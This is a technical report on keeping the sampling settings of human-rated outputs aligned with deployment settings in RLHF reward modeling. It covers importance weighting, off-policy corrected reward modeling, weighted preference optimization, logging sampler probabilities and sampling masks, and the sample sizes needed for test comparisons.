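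Real models are often more certain of the next token, which reduces the loss at each position, but their responses are usually longer. If a model put 99% of the probability on one token and 1% on another at every position, pairs of 100-token responses would keep about a quarter of their effective sample size after reweighting from T=1 to T=0.7, and pairs of 500-token responses would keep about 1/1,700.

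### Flattened weights

A common way to reduce the variance is to raise each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. At η=1 the weights are exact, and at η=0 every pair counts equally. Values in between introduce some bias, because the weighted ratings no longer represent the deployment distribution.

For a change of temperature, the bias has a simple meaning. In the three-token example, flattening the weights is the same as aiming at a temperature T′ between the old one and the new one, where

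1/T′ = 1 + η(1/T − 1)

The table applies this to a move from T=1 to T=0.7 with 65,000 pairs of 100-token responses.

| Power η | Temperature the weights aim at | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 5,700 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 33,000 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 65,000 |

In real text the match is only approximate, because Z_t varies from position to position. In the example, flattening with η=0.25 leaves a reasonable amount of data for training the reward model, but the data represents outputs at T=0.9 instead of T=0.7.

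A developer can also weight broad kinds of response instead of exact token sequences. In the earlier three-response example, garbled text made up 40% of outputs at one temperature and 5% at another. Weighting each good response by 0.95/0.6 and each garbled one by 0.05/0.4 makes ratings from the first temperature match the shares at the second, and reduces the effective number of pairs to about 44% of the actual number. The developer could estimate the shares from unrated samples. This method ignores any differences within each kind, so it also introduces some bias in exchange for lower variance.

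### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Ackermann and colleagues used importance weights to retrain a reward model as the policy changed. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), starts with ordinary RLHF, using rated pairs from the starting model and PPO to train the policy. After 100,000 training samples they stopped and did the following:

1. They calculated how much more or less probable the current policy made each old pair than the starting model did.
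2. They trained a new reward model on the same labels, weighted by those ratios.
3. They continued PPO with the new reward model, and now penalized distance from the current policy instead of the starting model. They also reset the optimizer and the value network, which predicts rewards during PPO.

They could repeat this cycle without new responses or labels. In a small demonstration with two-dimensional actions instead of text, exact weights kept the reward model accurate near the current policy. The policy came close to the optimum after three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled.

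The language experiments used Reddit summaries and a chatbot dataset with answers of at most 106 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled about 278,000 training pairs and evaluated the final policies. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the policies' outputs to the reference responses. One baseline, RLP-SPG, retrains the reward model on new responses with synthetic labels. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) is a weighted form of DPO.

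| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| WPO | 47.0% | 77.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 10.9% | 64.5% |
| PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
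| RLP-SPG | 57.1% | 72.8% | – | – | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| OCRM, two reward models | 71.4% | 87.7% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 25.3% | 68.5% |
| OCRM, three reward models | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

With three reward models, OCRM beat every baseline in all six columns. The first column averages three training runs, and the others come from single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano labeled the pairs and judged the results, OCRM had a win rate of 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for PPO. Training took 653 minutes instead of 549 on eight processors.

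It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a single-run comparison, PPO reached 59.6%, while OCRM reached 68.6% with two reward models and 71.7% with three. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the reference point of the distance penalty gave 67.5%, which accounts for most of the gain.

Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights almost completely in the language experiments, using η=0.001. If one pair's exact weight is a million times another's, its flattened weight is only 1.4% larger. They describe this as roughly a geometric mean over the tokens of a 106-token response, but a geometric mean would need η of about 0.009. Win rates at five combinations of settings, with η between 0.001 and 0.03, ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend. PPO's win rate was 64.4%. Their ablations do not include a new reward model trained with equal weights, which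 would have isolated the effect of reweighting.

They had a good reason to flatten the weights. They proved that the extra loss from having only N pairs is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

4W · R_N + W · C · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / N )

Here W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss on a pair, and R_N measures how flexibly the reward model can fit N pairs. The bound goes to zero as N grows, but it is proportional to W. For pairs of 100-token responses in the three-token example, moving from T=1 to T=0.7 gives a W of more than a trillion.

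The OCRM experiments also had mismatched settings. Ackermann and colleagues sampled the rated pairs at T=1, the PPO rollouts at T=0.7 and the evaluation outputs at T=0.01. They define the weights as ratios between policies and describe no correction for temperature. Even exact weights could not have corrected for the change to T=0.01. In the three-token example, nearly all the weight would fall on the response made up entirely of first tokens, which raters would never see in samples drawn at T=1. The trained policies still performed well at T=0.01, as Stiennon and colleagues' did, but the results don't show how much the mismatch reduced performance. If a developer used η=0.001 to correct for a move from T=1 to T=0.7, the weights would correspond to a temperature of 0.9996 in the three-token example, which is practically no correction.

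### Ratings that weights cannot repair

The weights are valid only if every response that is possible at deployment was also possible when the rated outputs were sampled. Softmax sampling meets this condition, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, but top-p and top-k sampling do not.

Suppose the rated outputs in the three-token example came from top-p sampling at 0.9 and the deployed outputs will come from untruncated sampling, both at T=1. Each rated token has a weight of 0.9, whether it is the first or the second, so every pair of 100-token responses has the same weight and reweighting doesn't change the reward model. Reweighting also can't add the missing responses, which are those that contain the third token.

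In the opposite case, where the rated responses were sampled without truncation and deployment uses top-p, the weights are valid but almost useless. A pair gets a weight of zero if either response contains the third token. Only about one 100-token response in 38,000 avoids that token, so in a set of 65,000 pairs, every weight would almost certainly be zero.

OCRM also requires the probability of each rated response under the model that generated it. Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons often included a human-written summary, which has no such probability. To calculate the probability of their best-of-n picks, a developer would have to account for the selection step as well as the sampling settings.

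### Weighted preference optimization

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement by leaving out the denominator. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by two weights, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. Each weight is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities under the policy being trained, so pairs that the policy is more likely to generate count more.

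Ackermann and colleagues object that this corrects the distribution only if the original sampler made all responses equally likely, which real language models do not. They accept it as a reasonable choice when the original probabilities are unknown. Taking the geometric mean also flattens the weights heavily, since it raises the weight of a 100-token response to the power 1/100. In the three-token example, applying WPO's weights to ratings of responses sampled at T=1 has the same effect as targeting T=0.99.

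An uncertain model gives low probabilities even to its own samples, so Zhou and colleagues tried two ways to adjust for this. One is the consistency weight that *InCo-DPO* later used, which treats sampling at T=1 as the standard. The other divides each token's probability by the highest probability at that position, which treats greedy decoding as the standard. They tested both on Mistral-7B with about 63,000 preference pairs written by other models. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

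| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 20.6% |
| WPO, no adjustment | 22.0% |
| WPO, greedy adjustment | 23.0% |
| WPO, T=1 adjustment | 24.4% |

The standard deviation across five training runs was 0.7 points for DPO and 1.4 for WPO with the T=1 adjustment, so the ranking of the two adjustments could be due to chance. Neither adjustment corrects for the settings that produced the training pairs. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added responses from the starting model, sampled at T=0.7 with top-p 0.95, but their default weights still used T=1 as the standard.

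Weighting only by the rejected response generally worked about as well as weighting by both, while weighting only by the chosen response usually did worse than plain DPO. For DPO, it may matter more that the rejected responses resemble the policy's own outputs than that the chosen ones do. This fits the earlier result that a mathematics model learned more from wrong answers sampled at T=0.7 than from those sampled at T=1. The finding might not hold for reward models, because Zhou and colleagues attribute it to DPO training the policy to imitate the chosen response and avoid the rejected one.

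The benefit did not always carry over to other tests. Ackermann and colleagues write that WPO consistently improved on DPO, but WPO was ahead in only three of the six columns in their results.

### Logging the distribution that drew the tokens

Importance weights are accurate only if the recorded probabilities are. Suppose the software samples with top-p at 0.9 but logs the probabilities from before truncation. In the three-token example, it draws the first token with probability 0.67 but records 0.6. Over 100 such tokens, the true probability of a response is about 38,000 times the recorded one. This factor would not affect the relative weights if it were the same for every response, but in real text it varies because truncation removes more probability at some positions than at others.

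The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where one program usually writes the rollouts and another updates the policy. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the causes of mismatch between the two programs. Their remedy is to make the sampler report the distribution it actually drew from. They also warn that converting tokens to text and back can produce a different token sequence, so the developer should store the tokens themselves. Their own experiments sampled at T=1 without truncation, which avoids the reporting error but does not measure its cost. (Even at identical settings, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to a token because of differences in their numerical calculations, which Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch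 in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, correct with capped weights.)

A software update can change how logged probabilities are calculated. According to a forum thread, *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, that version of vLLM started calculating its "processed" probabilities after top-k and top-p had removed tokens. The developer who opened the thread saw worse training results after upgrading, but later traced them to an unrelated bug in their own code.

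Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, measured what happens when the training program ignores truncation. They studied methods that compare several responses to the same prompt and give each an advantage, its reward minus the group's average. Adding a constant c to every advantage should make no difference on average. But if the sampler uses distribution μ and the training program assumes π, the constant changes the tokens' scores in proportion to

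c · (μ − π)

With top-p at 0.9, the three-token example gives +0.067c, +0.033c and −0.1c. A positive c makes the third token less likely and a negative c makes it more likely, regardless of the token's quality.

The advantages in a group add up to zero, but long responses contain more tokens and fail more often. If every token counts equally and over-length responses count as failures, the average advantage per token is usually negative. Training then raises the probability of the tokens that truncation removed, and the policy becomes more random.

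Importance ratios hardly help, because tokens outside the truncated list never appear in the rollouts. In the example, π/μ is 0.9 for both remaining tokens, so the weights shrink the unwanted push by a tenth but don't change its direction. Wang and colleagues found that exact token-level ratios left 98% of the effect in place on a 2-billion-parameter model. If the software logs untruncated probabilities, which they say vLLM does by default, the ratio is always 1 and doesn't reveal the mismatch. Exact token-level ratios do remove the push when the temperature changes without truncation.

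### Saving the sampling mask

A more effective correction gives the training program the same list of allowed tokens as the sampler. DeepSeek (2025) used this method, which it called "Keep Sampling Mask", for its V3.2 model. During rollouts, the software records which tokens top-p or top-k allowed at each position. During training, it applies the same list to the updated policy and rescales the remaining probabilities. In the three-token example, both programs then use probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0 before the first update.

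DeepSeek wanted to keep truncation because it keeps extremely improbable tokens out of the training targets. DeepSeek reports that combining top-p with the mask kept the language of the model's responses consistent during training, but gives no figures for the effect.

Wang and colleagues tested the same correction on a 9-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, sampling with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. After ten training steps without the correction, accuracy on held-out problems fell from 78.7% to 75.3%. With the correction, which restricted the training program to the sampler's tokens, accuracy rose to 84.2%, about the same as the 84.0% from untruncated sampling. The starting model had already gone through 20 uncorrected steps, so part of the gain may have been recovery from earlier damage.

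In longer runs with the 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to zero by step 50 without a correction but was 69.2% at step 100 with it. Wang and colleagues also surveyed training software, technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed their sampling settings, seven had an uncorrected mismatch in training.

A saved mask makes training consistent with truncated rollouts, but it has no information about the excluded tokens, which matters if users will receive untruncated outputs. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same kind of mask, but its experiments use a simpler solution, which is to sample every rollout at T=1 with top-p and top-k turned off. This makes saved masks unnecessary, but it allows the improbable tokens that DeepSeek wanted to avoid and creates a new mismatch if the developer serves the finished model with top-p.

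## How to keep rated and deployed outputs aligned in practice

No published study has tested a complete procedure for keeping rated and deployed outputs aligned, and existing guidance covers only part of the problem. Lambert advises developers to collect ratings on outputs from the current family of models, a need he calls "not well documented", but his chapter on preference data gives no sampling settings. The table gives a six-step procedure and the support for each step.

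| Step | What the developer does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes down the deployment distribution: the settings, the share of traffic at each, any selection step and the length limit | Reasoned, with measurements of how much a length limit matters |
| 2 | Stores the model version, temperature, truncation rule, token probabilities and n with every rated output | Tested in reinforcement learning, where wrong probabilities harmed training; reasoned for reward models |
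| 3 | Draws most rated outputs at the deployment settings and a minority at a higher temperature or from other policies | Partly tested, on DPO and on detectors; the size of the minority is a judgement |
| 4 | For best-of-n, asks raters to judge selected outputs as well as ordinary candidates | Reasoned, with a precedent at OpenAI |
| 5 | Tests the reward model on fresh ratings at each deployed setting | Reasoned, with experiments showing that results can change with temperature |
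| 6 | Collects ratings again when the settings change, and reweights old ones only for small changes | Calculated; tested only for changes in the policy's weights |

### Recording what users receive and what raters saw

The length limit belongs in the record because it can change most of the outputs. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy by its decoding settings and its stopping rule, which includes the length limit. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) uses much the same definition. When Zhang and colleagues sampled from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and three further-trained versions of it, 99.0% of outputs reached a 256-token limit and 9.7% reached a 768-token limit. If raters read outputs capped at 256 tokens and users receive outputs capped at 768, almost all the responses raters see will be unfinished, even if the temperature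 and top-p are the same.

In the second step, token probabilities are the easiest item to lose. verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, does not calculate them during rollouts by default, according to its parameter list, *训练配置参数与指标说明*. Li's *Rollout Correction*, verl's guide to reweighting, tells developers to turn the option on. The log should also note whether the probabilities were recorded before or after temperature and truncation were applied, which in vLLM depends on a flag. Recording them during the rollout is better than recalculating them later, because another program can give significantly different values for the same weights, as *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports.

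Storage is cheap. For 65,000 comparisons between 500-token responses, the log needs 65 million probabilities, or about 260 megabytes at four bytes each.

### Choosing which outputs to rate

The minority of outputs sampled at a higher temperature in the third step gives the reward model more examples of rare errors and gives raters some pairs that are easy to tell apart. It may also distort the ranking of good responses, as in the earlier example with two good responses, A and B, and a garbled one, C. In that example, garbled text made up 5% of outputs at the lower temperature and 40% at the higher one.

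Suppose one pair in five comes from the higher temperature, with both responses in a pair sampled at the same setting. The share of pairs that compare a good response with garbled text rises from 9.5% to 17.2%. B's lead over A shrinks from 0.16 to 0.11, but B still ranks first, which is the order raters prefer. The ranking reverses only when more than about 57% of the pairs come from the higher temperature.

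The threshold would be different if raters disagreed in other ways, and no published experiment has varied the share of higher-temperature pairs used to train a reward model. One in five is therefore a judgement to start from. A developer with enough ratings could train reward models on sets in which 10%, 20% and 40% of the pairs are higher-temperature, then keep the model that does best on test pairs sampled at the deployment settings.

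Some of the minority can come from other models, such as an earlier version of the current one. These may make mistakes that the current model makes too rarely for raters to see at any sensible temperature.

Ordinary candidates are not representative of the responses users receive from best-of-n. Half of the responses that best-of-16 returns score in the top 4.2% of candidates, and half of those that best-of-64 returns score in the top 1.1%. Among 65,000 random pairs of candidates, only about 120 would have both responses in the top 4.2%, and about eight would have both in the top 1.1%.

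To fill this gap, the developer can run the whole selection twice for the same prompt and ask raters to compare the two picks. To check the reward model, the developer can also ask raters to compare a pick with an ordinary candidate. If they often prefer the ordinary candidate, the reward model is probably overrating some kind of response.

Rating the outputs that best-of-n selects also works when the candidate pool mixes temperatures. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) illustrates best-of-n with a pool drawn partly at T=0.2 and partly at T=0.8. If the reward model tends to select the higher-temperature candidates, they will make up a larger share of what users receive than of the pool. They will make up the same larger share of the selected outputs sampled for rating, provided the developer builds the pool the same way for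 rating as for deployment.

### The case against strict matching

When the deployment temperature is low, drawing every rated output at the deployment settings wastes raters' time on nearly identical pairs. To illustrate how noisy preference data can be, Lambert shows two ChatGPT responses with very similar content that a user had to choose between.

If the model is confident, many comparisons can be wasted on identical or nearly identical responses. Suppose that at each of 100 positions, a model gives one token a probability of 99% and another token 1% at a temperature of 1. Two responses would be identical 14% of the time at that temperature and 75% of the time at 0.7. Software can discard exact duplicates before raters see them, but many remaining pairs will differ by only a word or two.

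Raters may have to guess on pairs sampled at low temperature, and a guess looks the same in the data as a real preference. If raters guess on 30% of pairs and always agree on the rest, they will agree with each other only 85% of the time. Lambert notes that some rating scales have no midpoint, which rules out ties, while Arena, a public site for comparing models, lets users declare a tie. A tie option is useful for low-temperature pairs because the share of ties shows how much of the raters' time is wasted.

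The objection is a good reason to mix settings in the training ratings, which can come from any settings that produce a better reward model. Experiments on preference pairs also tended to favour moderate temperatures over very low ones for training. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the test ratings, because they have to measure how well the reward model ranks the responses users receive, and pairs sampled at other settings don't measure that. A developer should therefore test at the deployed settings, even though test pairs sampled at a low temperature will be harder to judge.

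### How many test comparisons to collect

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends that tests reflect the conditions of actual use as far as practical. It also advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. NAAIMES wrote this for automated tests of language models, but a reward model is also an automated scorer, and a representative sample for it has to include outputs from each sampling setting used at deployment.

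The number of comparisons depends on the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. Suppose that a reward model agrees with raters on 70% of pairs at one setting and 65% at another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the developer needs

n = [ 1.96 · √(2 · 0.675 · 0.325) + 0.842 · √(0.70 · 0.30 + 0.65 · 0.35) ]² / 0.05² ≈ 1,377

or about 1,380 comparisons per setting. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.675 is the average of the two rates.

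| What the developer compares | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% and 60%, at two settings | about 360 per setting |
| 70% and 65%, at two settings | about 1,380 per setting |
| 70% and 67.5%, at two settings | about 5,400 per setting |
| 70% and 65%, for two reward models on the same pairs | about 630 in total |

The last row assumes that, on 20% of the pairs, exactly one of the two reward models agrees with the rater. It needs fewer comparisons because both models score the same easy and hard pairs. This row applies to the choice between an old reward model and a retrained one at a single setting.

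These figures assume that each pair comes from a different prompt. Pairs from the same prompt tend to be easy or hard together, so each adds less information. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their results, the developer has to multiply the required number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, 1,380 becomes about 1,930.

The developer can estimate the correlation from a small pilot, which should use the deployed temperature. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of repeated runs on coding problems at T=0.3, warns that its estimates of variation apply only to its own configuration and recommends a pilot at the temperature of interest.

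A developer who tests many settings also has to allow for false alarms. Even if the reward model is equally accurate everywhere, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of showing at least one significant difference. Testing each at the 1% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of comparisons needed to about 2,050 per setting.

### Comparing the reward model with the raters

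A fall from 70% to 65% doesn't show by itself that the reward model has a problem, because the pairs at the second setting may simply be harder to judge. To check, the developer needs at least two raters for each test pair. Let a be the reward model's rate of agreement with raters and g the raters' rate of agreement with each other. Under the same simple model used earlier for OpenAI's summaries, the share of pairs p in which the reward model picks the better response is given by

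2p − 1 = (2a − 1) / √(2g − 1)

Suppose raters agree with each other 72% of the time at T=1, and the reward model agrees with them 70% of the time. The formula then gives p = 80%. At T=0.3, the reward model agrees with raters 65% of the time. If raters agree with each other only 64% of the time there, p is 78%, so most of the drop in the reward model's agreement comes from harder pairs and retraining would gain little. If raters still agree with each other 72% of the time, p is 73%, which points to a weakness in the reward model.

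This correction is less precise than the raw figures. With 1,380 pairs and two raters per pair, the standard error of p at T=0.3 is roughly 3 points in the first case. The developer should also keep the instructions and the pool of raters the same at every setting. NAAIMES makes a similar distinction, advising evaluators to always score outputs in a comparable way but to choose how they generate them based on the purpose of the test.

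### Why evaluation at another temperature answers another question

Software defaults make it easy to evaluate at settings that neither training nor deployment uses. verl's *Config Explanation* lists defaults of T=1 sampling for training rollouts and greedy decoding for validation. verl's *LLM Best Practices (DAPO + Qwen3-235B)* instead recommends a validation temperature above 0 to prevent repetitive reasoning, and suggests starting from T=1 with top-p 0.7. It also suggests drawing as many as 64 responses per prompt on small test sets to reduce variance. These choices are sensible for tracking a training run, but neither page tells developers to validate at their deployment settings.

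Zhang and colleagues explain why the choice matters. A model's average score on a prompt x is

μ(x) = E[ r(x, Y) ], with Y drawn from the policy p

and the policy includes the temperature. They therefore describe a lower temperature as "a different generation policy", not a cheaper way to evaluate the same one. A precise measurement at T=0.3 is a precise measurement of the average score at T=0.3, and more samples won't turn it into an estimate for T=1. The accuracy of a reward model is also an average over sampled responses, so the same reasoning applies.

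Zhang and colleagues show how much sampling settings can change outputs, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and three updated versions of it. Under greedy decoding, the four models wrote 128 responses to 32 prompts, but only 80 of the responses were distinct, and on three prompts all four models wrote the same response. At T=1, each model wrote 16 responses per prompt, and nearly all of the 2,048 were distinct. A developer who compared the versions under greedy decoding would see far fewer differences between them. Zhang and colleagues did not score the responses in this experiment, so it does not show whether the settings change which version is better.

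In *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), raising the temperature at evaluation consistently lowered the math scores of models trained to be more certain of their own outputs, but often raised the scores of models trained by reinforcement learning. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) studied the mechanism of an intervention at T=0, where sampling adds no noise, and measured its practical benefit at T=0.6. According to the paper, measuring the benefit at T=0 would have understated the difference between conditions.

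Temperature doesn't always matter much. *First Things First* (2026) found that the accuracy of one model, Doubao-1.6-Seed, changed only moderately between T=0 and T=1, and that its tendency to refuse was stable. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of how models use software tools, QwQ-32B's main score was 75.47% at T=0 and 75.60% at a higher temperature, but the number of runs that ended in repetition fell from 34 to 22 in 1,000. That drop could be chance, though it fits the tendency of greedy decoding to produce loops, and it shows how an average score could stay stable while the rate of a rare fault changes. A developer can only find out whether a particular model is sensitive to temperature by testing it at more than one.

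Cost is a common reason for evaluating at convenient settings, and Zhang and colleagues offer a way to save money without changing the temperature. When a developer compares the average scores of two versions of a model, a response that both versions produce has no effect on the difference, so nobody needs to score it. Their method makes such matches more common:

1. It draws a response from the original model.
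2. It reuses that response for the updated model with probability min(1, p_updated/p_original), where the two probabilities are those of the whole response.
3. If it doesn't reuse the response, it draws another from the part of the updated model's distribution that exceeds the original's.

Each model's responses still follow its own distribution at the deployed settings. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, skipping the scores that cancel avoided scoring 83.9% of the different responses when the update was two training steps long, but only 21.6% when it was 32 steps. The method therefore suits frequent checks on small updates. It reduces the work of comparing policies, but not of measuring a reward model's accuracy.

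### When the settings change

New training ratings take time to arrange. Lambert describes typical contracts that deliver data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and some subjects need booking weeks in advance. A developer planning to change the temperature should first collect a new test set of only about 1,380 comparisons. If the reward model performs as well at the new setting as the raters' agreement allows, its old training ratings may be good enough for now. If it performs worse, the developer needs new training ratings, ideally collected before users receive outputs at the new setting.

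Reweighting can correct for a small change in settings, such as the move from T=1 to T=0.9 that kept about half of the effective sample size in the three-token example. Taking half as the limit is a judgement. The effective sample size should be calculated over whole pairs, because per-token figures can look fine even when reweighting has failed. For the move from T=1 to T=0.7, no single token's weight comes near the cap of 2.0 that Li gives as the default. The effective share of the data, which the training library Swift can log, is 0.96 when calculated per token but close to zero for pairs of 100-token responses.

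### A provider that fixes the settings

Matching is easiest for a provider that has removed its customers' sampling controls. It can draw most rated outputs at the fixed settings and still sample a minority at other temperatures, since the restriction applies only to customers. If the fixed temperature is 1, sampling at much higher temperatures may mainly add broken text that no user will see, so other policies are probably a better source of rare errors.

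Effort levels still vary between customers. A provider with five levels would need about 6,900 comparisons to test them all, far fewer than the 65,000 or so that OpenAI used for its summary reward models in 2020. The provider can also see how much traffic each level receives and divide its training ratings accordingly.

A customer who trains a separate reward model should collect new ratings on outputs sampled through the provider's API at the effort level their product uses. Old ratings of outputs from a model that allowed T=0.3 can be part of the minority.

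### An open-weight developer whose users choose the settings

The developer of an open-weight model can't complete the first step, but it can generate most of its rated outputs at the settings it recommends and spread the rest over the range users are likely to try. The detector experiments suggest that such a mix prevents the worst failures but sometimes lowers accuracy.

The developer should then publish the reward model's accuracy at each tested setting. If accuracy is 72% at T=0.3 and 62% at T=1.2, the average for users could be almost anywhere between the two, depending on the settings they choose, so they would learn little from a single figure. The developer should also publish the settings of the rated outputs, but developers currently disclose far less than this. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect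 it.

### A product with different settings for different tasks

A product might extract facts from documents at T=0 (90% of its traffic), answer questions at T=0.7 (8%) and write stories at T=1.1 (2%). The developer can divide training ratings roughly by traffic, with a minimum for each task, but should not divide test ratings that way. Out of 4,140 test comparisons, stories would get only 83, and an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 5 points. Dividing the comparisons equally gives each task 1,380.

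The developer should also check each task separately. If the reward model agrees with raters 72% of the time on extraction, 70% on questions and 55% on stories, its traffic-weighted average is 71.5%, which hides that it is barely better than guessing on stories.

Temperature may not be the cause of that gap, since stories may be harder to judge at any setting. To check, the developer can sample responses to the same story prompts at T=0.7 and T=1.1 and collect ratings of both sets. If the reward model falls short of the raters' agreement only at T=1.1, more training ratings at that temperature are likely to help. If it falls short at both, it needs more ratings of stories in general.

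Extraction raises another difficulty. At T=0 the model gives only one response per prompt, so the second response in each pair has to come from another source and won't match what users receive. A reward model could then score well by learning to recognise the greedy response. Comparing the greedy responses of two candidate versions avoids this problem and tests the reward model on a decision the developer has to make, whether to release the new version.
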